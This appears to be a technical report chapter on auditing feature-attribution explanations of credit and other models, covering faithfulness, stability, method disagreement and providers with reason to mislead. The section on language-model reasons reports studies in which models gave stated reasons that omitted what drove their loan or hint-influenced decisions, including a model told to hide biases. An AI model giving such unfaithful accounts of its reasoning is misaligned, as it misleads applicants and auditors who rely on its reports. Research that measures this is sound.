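A deletion test compares an explanation with how the model's score changes when the analyst removes an input. In single deletion, the analyst sets one input to its reference value and records the change in the score. The input with the largest attribution should cause the largest change. In incremental deletion, the analyst removes inputs one after another, starting with the most important, and the score should fall faster than when the order is random.

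For the refused applicant, setting low income to zero lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.30, and so does setting high debt to zero. These two falls add up to 1.20, but setting both to zero lowers the score by only 0.80. Each fall includes the 0.40 that arises only when both problems are present, so adding the falls counts that 0.40 twice. In incremental deletion, the first deletion lowers the score by 0.60 and the second by 0.20, so whichever problem is deleted first appears three times as important as the other. The Shapley values of 0.40 each are correctly calculated but match neither set of falls. An auditor should therefore not fail an explanation just because its numbers differ from the falls in a deletion test.

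The result also depends on what the analyst replaces the removed input with. The table shows the fall in the applicant's score under three definitions of removal. Half of the applicants in the population have high debt, half have low income, and the new customers are exactly those with low income.

| What replaces the removed input | Income removed | Debt removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
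| Zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Values drawn from all applicants | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Values drawn from applicants who match on the remaining inputs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Income gets a zero in the last row for the same reason that it does under restricted shuffling: customer status still determines it.

A correct explanation can look unfaithful if the auditor tests it with different reference data. In the reference group where 90% of people have low income and 10% have high debt, the applicant's Shapley values are 0.042 for income and 0.522 for debt. Setting either feature to zero lowers the score by the same amount, which seems to contradict this ranking. If the auditor instead draws replacement values from that same group, the score falls by 0.06 without income and by 0.54 without debt, which matches the ranking. The auditor can run the test with the explanation's reference group to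 check whether the provider calculated the Shapley values correctly, and with the group that suits the claim to check whether those values are relevant to it.

Deleting part of an input can also produce one unlike the model's training data. If an analyst blacks out part of an X-ray, the score may change because of the black patch rather than the missing tissue. Blacking out patches of the same size elsewhere shows how much of the change the patch itself could explain. Another remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the gap with values based on neighbouring pixels.

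### Retraining without the input

Some analysts remove the inputs the explanation ranks as most important from the training data as well, then train a new model. The best-known version of this test is ROAR, short for remove and retrain. If accuracy falls sharply, they take this to mean that the explanation identified inputs that mattered. The new model is trained with those values missing, so a drop in accuracy no longer reflects unfamiliar inputs.

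Katakam applied ROAR to income data on 45,222 people and to data on 30,000 credit card customers. To rank the features, he averaged each method's attributions over all the training cases, except for LIME, where he used only 500 to save computing time. He then replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of features with their averages, retrained the network each time, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features replaced. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster. The areas were between 0.394 and 0.401 on the income data and between 0.374 and 0.383 on the credit card data. Integrated gradients ranked first on one dataset and LIME on the other, while AGOP-IxG ranked last and third, respectively.

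Katakam concludes that all five methods identified comparably important features. But the experiment had no random ranking for comparison, so the results could also mean that the test can't tell good rankings from bad ones. For four of the methods, accuracy on the income data even rose from 81.5% to about 82% after 5% to 10% of features were removed. Katakam attributes this to correlated features that could replace the missing ones.

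ROAR is a poor test of whether an explanation matches a particular model, because the retrained model can replace a deleted input with another that carries the same information. Suppose all of a lender's new customers have low incomes and none of its other customers do. If the lender deleted income and retrained, the new model could produce the same scores from customer status. ROAR would then rate income as unimportant, although the original model depends on it. The test measures how much information an input adds to the other inputs, which is useful to someone choosing inputs for a new model. An auditor who wants to know why the existing model refused an applicant has to test that model.

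### What attributions can't establish

Even a correctly calculated attribution may give no information about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods whose attributions obey the sum rule, which the paper calls completeness, and are also linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if the analyst had explained its function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

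Suppose a model's only input is the applicant's debt. Half the people in the reference data owe nothing and score 0.30, and the other half owe €20,000 and score 0.70. The applicant owes €10,000 and scores 0.50, which is also the average for the reference group, so debt gets an attribution of zero.

That zero is compatible with both a model whose score rises in a straight line from 0.30 to 0.70 and one that has the same three scores but falls from 0.55 at €9,000 to 0.45 at €11,000. Repaying €1,000 would lower the applicant's score to 0.48 under the straight-line model but raise it to 0.55 under the other. An auditor can't tell from the attribution which model the lender has, or even that debt matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only feature relevant to a prediction has a SHAP score of zero.

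The theorem generalises this. Imagine an auditor who uses only the attribution to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near a case, for example that the score doesn't respond to debt and that it does. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

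specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that some reference data lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a suitable function made of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition. The theorem doesn't cover the loan formula, whose inputs are all 0 or 1, or models known to be linear. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average gives the feature's weight, unless that difference is zero.

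The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested attributions on 20 cases per network. They checked whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and every method did about as well as guessing on images.

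Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 model runs would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output can't change faster than a known rate. Tree ensembles violate that assumption because their scores jump, so an auditor with access to the trees should test values on both sides of each split.

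*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features unranked.

### Inputs that get credit without predicting the outcome

A model can use an input that has no association with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may use age to adjust the reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another input, which improves predictions.

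Suppose healthy younger patients have a reading of 120 and healthy older ones 140, and the disease adds 20 in both groups. The model subtracts the normal reading for the patient's age, so it returns 0 for every healthy patient and 20 for every sick one. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, age alone doesn't help predict the disease. But without age, a reading of 140 could come from a sick younger patient or a healthy older one, so the model's accuracy can be no higher than 75%. An explanation that attributes a large share of the model's output to age would therefore pass a deletion test.

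Haufe and colleagues list many methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, including LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and permutation importance. Whether Shapley values do so may depend on the value function. An earlier benchmark on linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), counted only features associated with the outcome as important and found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

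By that standard, crediting age is an error. It still describes the model correctly, because changing the recorded age of a sick younger patient lowers the score from 20 to 0. The mistake would be to infer that age predicts the disease. A doctor could make that inference from a heatmap or bar chart, and a bank's validator could make a similar one about a protected attribute. If an explanation gives age a large share in a credit model, the model may treat older applicants as riskier, or it may use age to correct another input. The provider has to find out which by looking at how the inputs and outcomes vary together.

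Some newer methods are designed to remove this credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents PatternLocal, which starts with a local linear fit such as LIME's and then measures how each input varies with the fitted output among nearby cases. In the blood pressure example, the model's output doesn't vary with age, so age would get no credit. PatternLocal may suit a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but it would be the wrong evidence for a lender's claim that age played no part, since it could give zero credit to an input that the model uses.

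### Right answers to narrower questions

These results do not make every attribution wrong. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations with ordinary statistics. An average can describe a dataset correctly without showing how spread out the values are. On this view, a method should come with a statement of the specific question it answers. Chen and colleagues similarly argued that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues also accept that different people need different explanations, but they object that most methods were designed without a defined question.

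The defence works for a provider that claims only that an interventional Shapley value divides the difference between the applicant's score and a stated reference average. That claim is correct, and neither the impossibility theorem nor the suppressor example contradicts it. But the defence doesn't help a provider that uses the same value to tell a customer what to change, or to assure a supervisor that an attribute had no influence. Testing those claims requires rerunning the model with the input changed. The reruns often take less computation than the attribution did, so a provider has little excuse for relying on inference from the attribution instead.

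### Reasons written by a language model

A lender might ask a language model to assess an application and write the reasons for its decision. An auditor can test those reasons by changing one fact in the application, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the new text cites that fact. Deleting an input and comparing numbers won't test them, because the text contains no numerical attributions.

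*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models by inserting words into short texts. One task was to judge whether a statement followed from a description. In one example, a model gave a 99.8% probability that the description left the question open. After the researchers added "greyish" before "building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the statement followed, but its explanation did not mention the added word.

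Counting only these omissions would reward a model that repeats the whole application in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count irrelevant changes that the text mentions, and calculate the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose an auditor makes 100 changes to loan applications, with these results:

| | Text cites the change | Text doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
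| Decision changes | 15 | 5 |
| Decision stays the same | 10 | 70 |

The text cites 75% of the influential changes, and the correlation is 0.58. Citing all 100 changes would cover every influential one but not show which ones mattered. Larger models were more faithful on every measure in the study.

#### Loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasons seven language models gave for their decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications matched what influenced those decisions. Software proposed attributes that might matter, wrote paired versions of each application, and looked for attributes that shifted approvals but appeared in the stated reasons for at most 30% of the changed decisions. Five models approved women more often, by up to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants with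 proficient English 4.8 points more often.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the explanation for the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle, while the explanation for the approval described it as outweighed by other strengths. A loan officer would probably find either explanation sensible.

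To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model instructions to favour certain applicants. The method found 85% of the biases that the model had been told to hide and correctly excluded all those the model stated openly. Because the method looks for a net shift in approvals, it could still miss an attribute that changed equal numbers of decisions in each direction. It also counts a denial as a mention, so if a model writes that an applicant's heritage is irrelevant, the method treats heritage as disclosed even when heritage changed the decision. An auditor checking refusal letters should count such a denial as a false reason.

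#### Deciding what counts as a mention

Another common test adds a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed answer, and checks how often the model acknowledges the hint when it switches to the hinted answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with openly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

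These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 changed answers. Searching for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models raised it to 82.6%, but a language model that required the hint to be an actual reason for the answer gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion or an authority, the panel's figure was 97.3% and the stricter judge's was 53.9%. One model ranked first under the panel and seventh under the stricter judge. A provider that reports a faithfulness rate should therefore supply the judge's instructions and a sample of its decisions, and the auditor should judge some of the texts by hand.

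#### Predicting other decisions

Changing one fact at a time can miss joint effects, such as the one between income and debt in the loan model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used pairs of real records that differed in up to two features. They asked other models to predict the second decision, with and without the explanation of the first, and measured the gain as

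(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, provides 20% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. They therefore contained information about how the models decided.

Most of that information did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 family's explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next decision wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained its choice to let a vehicle continue straight on as a preference for not intervening, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped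 the pedestrians' genders. A validator can use the average gain to compare models, but it does not show whether an individual customer's explanation is true, which is what the customer needs to know.

Some statements are easy to check one by one. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models changed an input in a way they predicted would reverse their own decision, and researchers then ran the changed version. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of changes that reversed the decision. A lender could run the same check before sending a letter and withhold any suggestion that fails. It should repeat each run several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same application.

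Providers can also train models to do better on these tests. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning inserted words only when those words changed the decision. The correlation between the words' influence on the decision and the model's mention of them rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly or not at all when the change to the prompt was an added user opinion. An auditor should therefore ask which kinds of changes the provider used in training, and test the model with others.

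## Testing whether the explanation is stable

An explanation can match the model when it is first tested and still come out differently the next time. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the method is rerun, or when the input or the model's training changes slightly. An explanation can also change because the provider has switched methods. These causes have different remedies, so an auditor should test for them one at a time.

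| What changes | What stays fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Model, applicant, method and settings | Rerun with new random seeds and compare the values and the top reasons |
| The input | Model, method and seed | Change the inputs slightly and check whether the explanation changes as the model's behaviour does |
| The training | Type of model, method and applicant | Retrain several equally accurate models and explain the same applicant with each |
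| The method | Model, applicant and output explained | Match the settings as far as possible, then compare the charts |

### Repeat runs

Much software estimates Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of feature orderings, so its results vary from run to run. In the loan example with all-zero reference data, income's contribution is 0.20 in orderings where it comes before debt and 0.60 where it comes after. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is 0.20 divided by the square root of the number of orderings, or 0.04 with 25 orderings and 0.01 with 400. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which in this example is about 0.02 either way with 400 orderings.

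Even with this precision, the reason that ranks first can change from run to run. Income and debt share 0.80 in every ordering, so if the estimate for income is slightly above 0.40, the estimate for debt is slightly below it. One run with 400 orderings might report 0.41 for income and 0.39 for debt, and the next might report the reverse. Using more orderings shrinks the gap, but each feature still has the higher estimate in about half of the runs. Pairing every ordering with its reverse removes the error here, because income comes before debt once and after it once in each pair, so each pair gives exactly 0.40 to both. In larger models, pairing usually reduces the error without removing it.

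#### Setting the sample size

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of orderings needed to separate two features:

n = (z / gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²).

The gap is the difference between the two estimates in a pilot run, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single orderings, and z is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. Suppose a pilot run on another model gives estimates of 0.30 for debt and 0.25 for income, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. The formula gives 123 orderings per feature, but it would give 3,074 if the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.05.

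These numbers are minimums. Even if the pilot estimates are exactly right, a new run with 123 orderings has only about an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 337 orderings. The formula also assumes a separate sample of orderings for each feature. If the software uses the same orderings for both features, the analyst needs the standard deviation of the difference, which is 0.40 in the loan example.

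A provider cannot keep adding orderings until the test passes, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest either discarding the samples behind a failed comparison and drawing new ones, or using a stricter test designed for repeated looks.

#### When to report a tie

No sample size can separate income from debt in the loan example, because their true values are equal. The provider therefore needs a rule for ties, and should write it down before explaining real decisions. For instance, the provider could decide that differences below 0.05 do not matter. If the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin, the provider presents the two reasons as equal in the letter. If the interval extends beyond the margin but excludes zero, the provider can rank them. Otherwise the provider takes a larger sample or states that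 the order is uncertain. With this rule and 1,000 shared orderings, the provider would report income and debt as tied in about 95% of runs.

Uncertain rankings are common in practice. Goldwasser and Hooker explained a neural network's predictions for 30 people in the German Credit dataset. For more than a quarter of these people, they could not confirm the top-ranked feature at the 5% significance level.

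Drawing new reference data for each run adds another source of variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports an experiment on a fixed neural network, with five runs per case and 100 reference rows per run. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the leading feature differed between two runs on the same applicant in 42.9% of comparisons. On German Credit, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. The software did not fully control the sampling of feature sets, so some of this variation may not come from the reference rows.

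The choice of measure can hide such changes. In the same study, almost no pairs of explanations differed in their numerical values by more than a threshold based on random attributions. But when the researchers compared the top three features on Give Me Some Credit, 49% of pairs exceeded the corresponding threshold. Small changes in value can reorder a list when many features have similar values. Since customers and loan officers read the list, an auditor should measure changes in the top reasons as well as in the numbers. The auditor should also test confident predictions, because rankings varied even for applicants whose predicted probability was above 0.9 or below 0.1.

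The test does not need many runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), the number of runs had little effect on the stability estimates for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a counterfactual method, although five runs exaggerated the differences between features on one dataset. A provider can make every run identical by fixing the random seed, but this repeats the same sampling error. The auditor has to change the seed to see how large the error is.

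### Small input changes

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation φ when the input x moves by no more than a distance r:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

A Lipschitz measure divides the distance the explanation moves by the distance the input moves. Suppose low income and high debt can take any value from 0 to 1 in the loan formula. If the refused applicant's value for low income falls from 1 to 0.95, her Shapley values fall from 0.40 to 0.38 for income and from 0.40 to 0.39 for debt. The explanation has moved by 0.022 and the input by 0.05, so the ratio is about 0.45. The ratio depends on the units of the inputs, so the provider has to report how it scaled them. An auditor who tries only a sample of nearby inputs may also miss the one with the highest ratio.

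A large ratio can reflect a sharp change in the model's output rather than a fault in the explanation. The real loan model treats income below €2,000 a month as low. An applicant with high debt who earns €1,990 scores 0.90, and the explanation attributes 0.40 each to income and debt. One who earns €2,010 scores 0.30, with 0 attributed to income and 0.20 to debt. An explanation that stayed the same across those €20 would be wrong.

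To find out whether an explanation has changed for a good reason, the auditor has to rerun the model on inputs close to each case and see whether its response to each input has changed too. Comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the score is not enough, because two similar cases can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose a model treats income below €2,000 as low and debt above €10,000 as high. If an applicant who earns €1,990 and owes €9,990 scores 0.30 because of low income, and another who earns €2,010 and owes €10,010 scores 0.30 because of high debt, their explanations should differ even though their scores are the same.

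Many neural networks are made up of flat pieces joined at their edges, so the score varies gradually while the gradient stays constant within a piece and jumps at the boundary. A gradient explanation can therefore change abruptly, without good reason, between two nearly identical applicants with nearly identical scores. Averaging gradients over many noisy copies of the input reduces these jumps. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging need not make the explanation less faithful overall, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour near a point rather than its behaviour at that point.

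### Retraining

One training seed might produce the loan formula, and another the model that uses customer status instead of income. If every new customer has low income and nobody else does, the two models are equally accurate. With all-zero reference data, the first model's explanation for the refused applicant attributes 0.40 each to income and debt, while the second's uses customer status and debt. Each explanation is faithful to its own model. The letter should give the reasons of the model that made the decision, but neither explanation is good evidence of what makes a borrower risky.

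Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how individual parts of training contribute to such differences. They trained sets of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training cases, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then compared explanations from similarly accurate networks that had put the same case in the same class. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between the explanations' top features. On images, the effects of the three kinds of change differed less.

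Changing the order of the training cases often produced more networks with close to the best accuracy than changing the starting weights did, but the explanations of those networks agreed more. An auditor should therefore compare the explanations directly, rather than rely on the number of equally good models, and make sure that the provider changed the starting weights. If the training software uses no randomness, retraining on the same data produces the same model, so the test has to vary the data, which will also change in the provider's next update.

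#### How often the order reverses

*The Attribution Impossibility* measures how often retraining reverses the ranking of correlated features. Across 50 tree ensembles trained on breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Rankings are therefore unstable only when features are similar in importance as well as correlated.

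The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. That figure may overstate the effect of retraining alone, because each new seed also changed the split between training and test cases. On the breast cancer data, fixing the split reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

The recommended test is to train at least five models and compute

Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √M),

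where M is the number of models. The paper treats a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96. This is too lenient, because Z shows whether the average order is established and an auditor also needs to know whether the next model will follow it. By the paper's own formula, the chance that a retrained model reverses the order is Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A pair that just passes with five models has a 19% chance of reversing. With 25 models the chance is 35%, since a larger sample can detect a smaller average difference. The provider should report this reversal rate alongside Z.

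#### Averaging over models

The paper's remedy is to average the importance values of 25 or more models. This made rankings on synthetic data very stable, but the two cell measurements still swapped places in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. They never swapped with averages of 50 models, probably because the researchers had trained only 50, so every average was the same.

A validator can use averages to describe what models trained on these data tend to rely on. Apicella and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread, such as how often each feature ranks among the top ones. In a refusal letter, however, an average can be false. Averaging the explanations of the two loan models gives 0.40 for debt, 0.20 for income and 0.20 for customer status. These figures describe neither model, and the letter would cite customer status even if the lender had used the model that ignores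 it. The average would be correct only if the lender made its decisions by averaging the two models' scores.

### The disagreement problem

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they counted as disagreement and used the answers to develop measures of it. They then ran an online study of how data scientists resolve such conflicts and found that the participants had no principled, established way to do so. The participants may therefore have been relying on misleading explanations when choosing models.

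The measures capture different kinds of conflict. Suppose two methods explain a refusal by a larger credit model and list these top three features:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt, +0.30 | Income, +0.28 |
| 2 | Income, +0.25 | Debt, +0.27 |
| 3 | Years at address, −0.10 | Years at address, +0.05 |

The two methods' top-three lists contain the same features, so feature agreement, the share of top features that appear in both lists, is 100%. Rank agreement, which also requires the same position, is one in three. Sign agreement, which requires the same direction of effect but not the same position, is two in three. For a refusal letter, the disagreement over the direction of years at address may be the most serious, because only one method presents it as a reason for refusal. Overlap figures should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random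 lists of five features out of 20 share 25% of their features on average, and in a model with only three features, the top-three lists always contain the same features.

According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

#### Error or different questions

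Disagreement between methods is evidence of error when they should give the same answer. If two programs compute interventional Shapley values with the same reference rows and their results differ by more than sampling error, at least one of them is wrong. But most comparisons involve methods that measure different quantities, so their results can differ without either being wrong, as with the refused loan applicant's Shapley values of 0.40 and gradients of 0.60.

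Sarpong and Commey propose a check before treating a difference between two explanation methods as a real disagreement. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, compares their value functions and baselines, and then estimates each method's sampling error with a much larger sample. Only a difference that remains after these steps is substantive. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) supports comparing baselines, noting that a feature relevant under one baseline can become irrelevant under another. It also warns that the way software displays attributions can mislead readers.

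Much of the measured disagreement probably arises because the methods use different definitions, but it can still do harm. A customer receives one list of reasons and cannot tell that another method would have produced a different one. A provider can defend its list as the answer to a legitimate question only if it chose that question in advance and the question matches the claim in the letter.

Agreement is weak evidence too, because methods that share unsuitable reference data can give the same misleading answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. A model can achieve this by having fewer joint effects. If the lender removed the 0.40 joint term from its formula, Shapley values from a zero baseline, gradients and LIME slopes would all be 0.20 for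 both income and debt. A provider may reasonably prefer such a model if it predicts well enough. But once agreement is a training target, it no longer provides independent support for the explanations.

### Stable but wrong

A standard letter that gave being a new customer as the reason for every refusal would pass every stability test, because the reason would be the same in every run, for similar applicants and after retraining. It would still be a false account of how the loan model reached each decision.

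Real software can also produce more consistent explanations by computing a different quantity. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, condensing the reference rows into clusters greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations, depending on the model, had top-three lists that differed from those based on the full reference data by more than the study's threshold. The quantity changed because the clusters define a different comparison group.

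*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) measured repeatability, faithfulness and usefulness separately on 590,540 card transactions. The study used four types of model, including XGBoost (a tree ensemble) and an LSTM (a neural network that reads a card's transactions in sequence).

| Measure | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between two runs on the same model | Not applicable, no random sampling | 0.990 |
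| Agreement of importance rankings across three retrained models (1 = identical) | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| Overlap of the top ten columns after adding 1% noise to continuous inputs | 0.654 | 0.997 |
| Share of the fraud-case effect lost when replacing the top ten columns | 56% | 38% |
| Success in detecting later fraud (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The LSTM had the more stable explanations, but XGBoost's were more faithful in the replacement test and its predictions were much better. An overlap of 0.654 means about two of XGBoost's top ten columns changed. A tree ensemble's output jumps as its inputs change, so some of those changes may correctly reflect the model. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method, because Uddin used path-dependent TreeSHAP for XGBoost and a gradient method for the LSTM. An earlier version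 of the study used a different method and definition of stability and found the LSTM's explanations unstable, but Uddin withdrew that conclusion in the revised version. Interpreting a stability figure therefore requires knowing the method and test that produced it.

To test usefulness, Uddin combined the two models and used the agreement between their explanations to set each model's weight for each transaction. This improved on XGBoost alone by 0.002 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.007), so there was no detectable benefit. The benefit over a fixed weighting was also no larger where the LSTM's explanations were more repeatable.

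### Combining the results in a trust score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, average robustness and fidelity into a single trust score. Robustness, their measure of stability, is 1 minus the average change in an explanation after adding random noise to the input. Fidelity, their measure of faithfulness, is based on replacing the top features with their averages. They applied the score to models of malnutrition in Madagascar, trained on a dataset of 253 records.

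Similar combined scores can hide large differences in robustness and fidelity. SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model scored 0.799, with a robustness of 0.978 and a fidelity of 0.620. Those of a neural network trained to avoid overfitting scored 0.807, with a robustness of 0.748 and a fidelity of 0.866. An auditor worried about reasons that vary between similar people would want to see the robustness scores separately.

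The fidelity part has a more serious problem. The printed formula is

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with top features replaced)| / |f(x)|,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper's text interprets a value near 1 as a sign that replacing the top features changes the prediction noticeably. The formula gives 1 when the prediction does not change at all. If an explanation of the loan refusal named customer status as the top feature, replacing it would leave the score at 0.90, so fidelity would be 1. If the explanation named income, and half of all applicants had low income, replacing it with the average would lower the score to 0.60 and fidelity to 0.67. The false explanation would earn the higher trust score.

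The published results match the formula rather than the text. For the original neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by 1.6% on average, and replacing SHAP's changed it by 16.1%. SHAP's features mattered more to the prediction, yet LIME received the higher trust score, 0.812 against 0.729. Reversing the fidelity term would give SHAP the higher score.

Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance and that choosing the weights requires judgement. They also found that fidelity stopped distinguishing good explanations from bad ones when a model was overconfident. For XGBoost with SHAP, fidelity was 0.620 whether they replaced three features or 82 of the 83.

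Averaging the two scores would still be a problem if the formula were corrected. With equal weights, a perfectly stable explanation with no faithfulness would score 0.50, the same as one that scored 0.50 on both measures. A provider should therefore report the two results separately, along with the minimum it set for each before the test.

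## Checking explanations when the provider has reason to mislead

Most tests of faithfulness and stability assume that the provider hands over the real model, answers queries honestly and discloses its settings. A provider has less reason to do so when a true explanation could make it lose a lawsuit. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the explanation to be right, as when developers debug their own model or a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, interests conflict. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to show that the lender discriminated against her, while the lender wants to give a reason she cannot contest.

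Repeated contact also gives a company a reason to improve its explanations, because doctors who keep getting poor ones from a tool will stop trusting it. Most refused applicants receive one letter and have no such influence. Conflicts of interest can arise inside a bank too, where a model team that needs the validators' approval benefits from showing them a reassuring chart.

### The argument against relying on the provider

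Bordt and colleagues start from the premise that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Many explanations fit the same decision, and no general rule identifies the correct one. The provider usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, so it can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it best. An outside examiner could check whether the explanations are at least consistent with the decisions, but this requires querying the model. With that access, the examiner can test the decisions for discrimination directly, without relying on the explanations.

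Their experiments show how much choice a provider has. They found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in the German Credit data, which describe each person by 20 features. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals they generated from a tree ensemble for a typical person also worked for a logistic regression.

Choosing a different but equally good model, or different reference data, can also change the explanations. On data about diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP charts could differ for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On breast cancer data, the linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement and the random forest had none, although both models had similarly low error. In a constructed example with two population groups, switching the reference data from one group to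 both moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

These experiments used small public datasets, and they show what a provider could do rather than how often providers do it. None required tampering with a model or an explanation method. Other researchers have deliberately produced misleading explanations in experiments.

### Where the argument goes too far

Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings. But the provider loses much of its freedom when someone else chooses the question that the explanation must answer. For a given value function and reference data, only one set of Shapley values is correct. Similarly, the claim that the lender would have approved the refused applicant if her debt had been modest is either true or false, whether or not the model has a single true reason for refusing her.

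They anticipate this objection and reply that nobody can identify uniquely reasonable settings. But an audit does not need the settings to be unique. Companies can value their inventory in several defensible ways, and accounting rules require them to choose one and apply it consistently. A provider that had to commit to an explanation method before making any decisions would be in a similar position.

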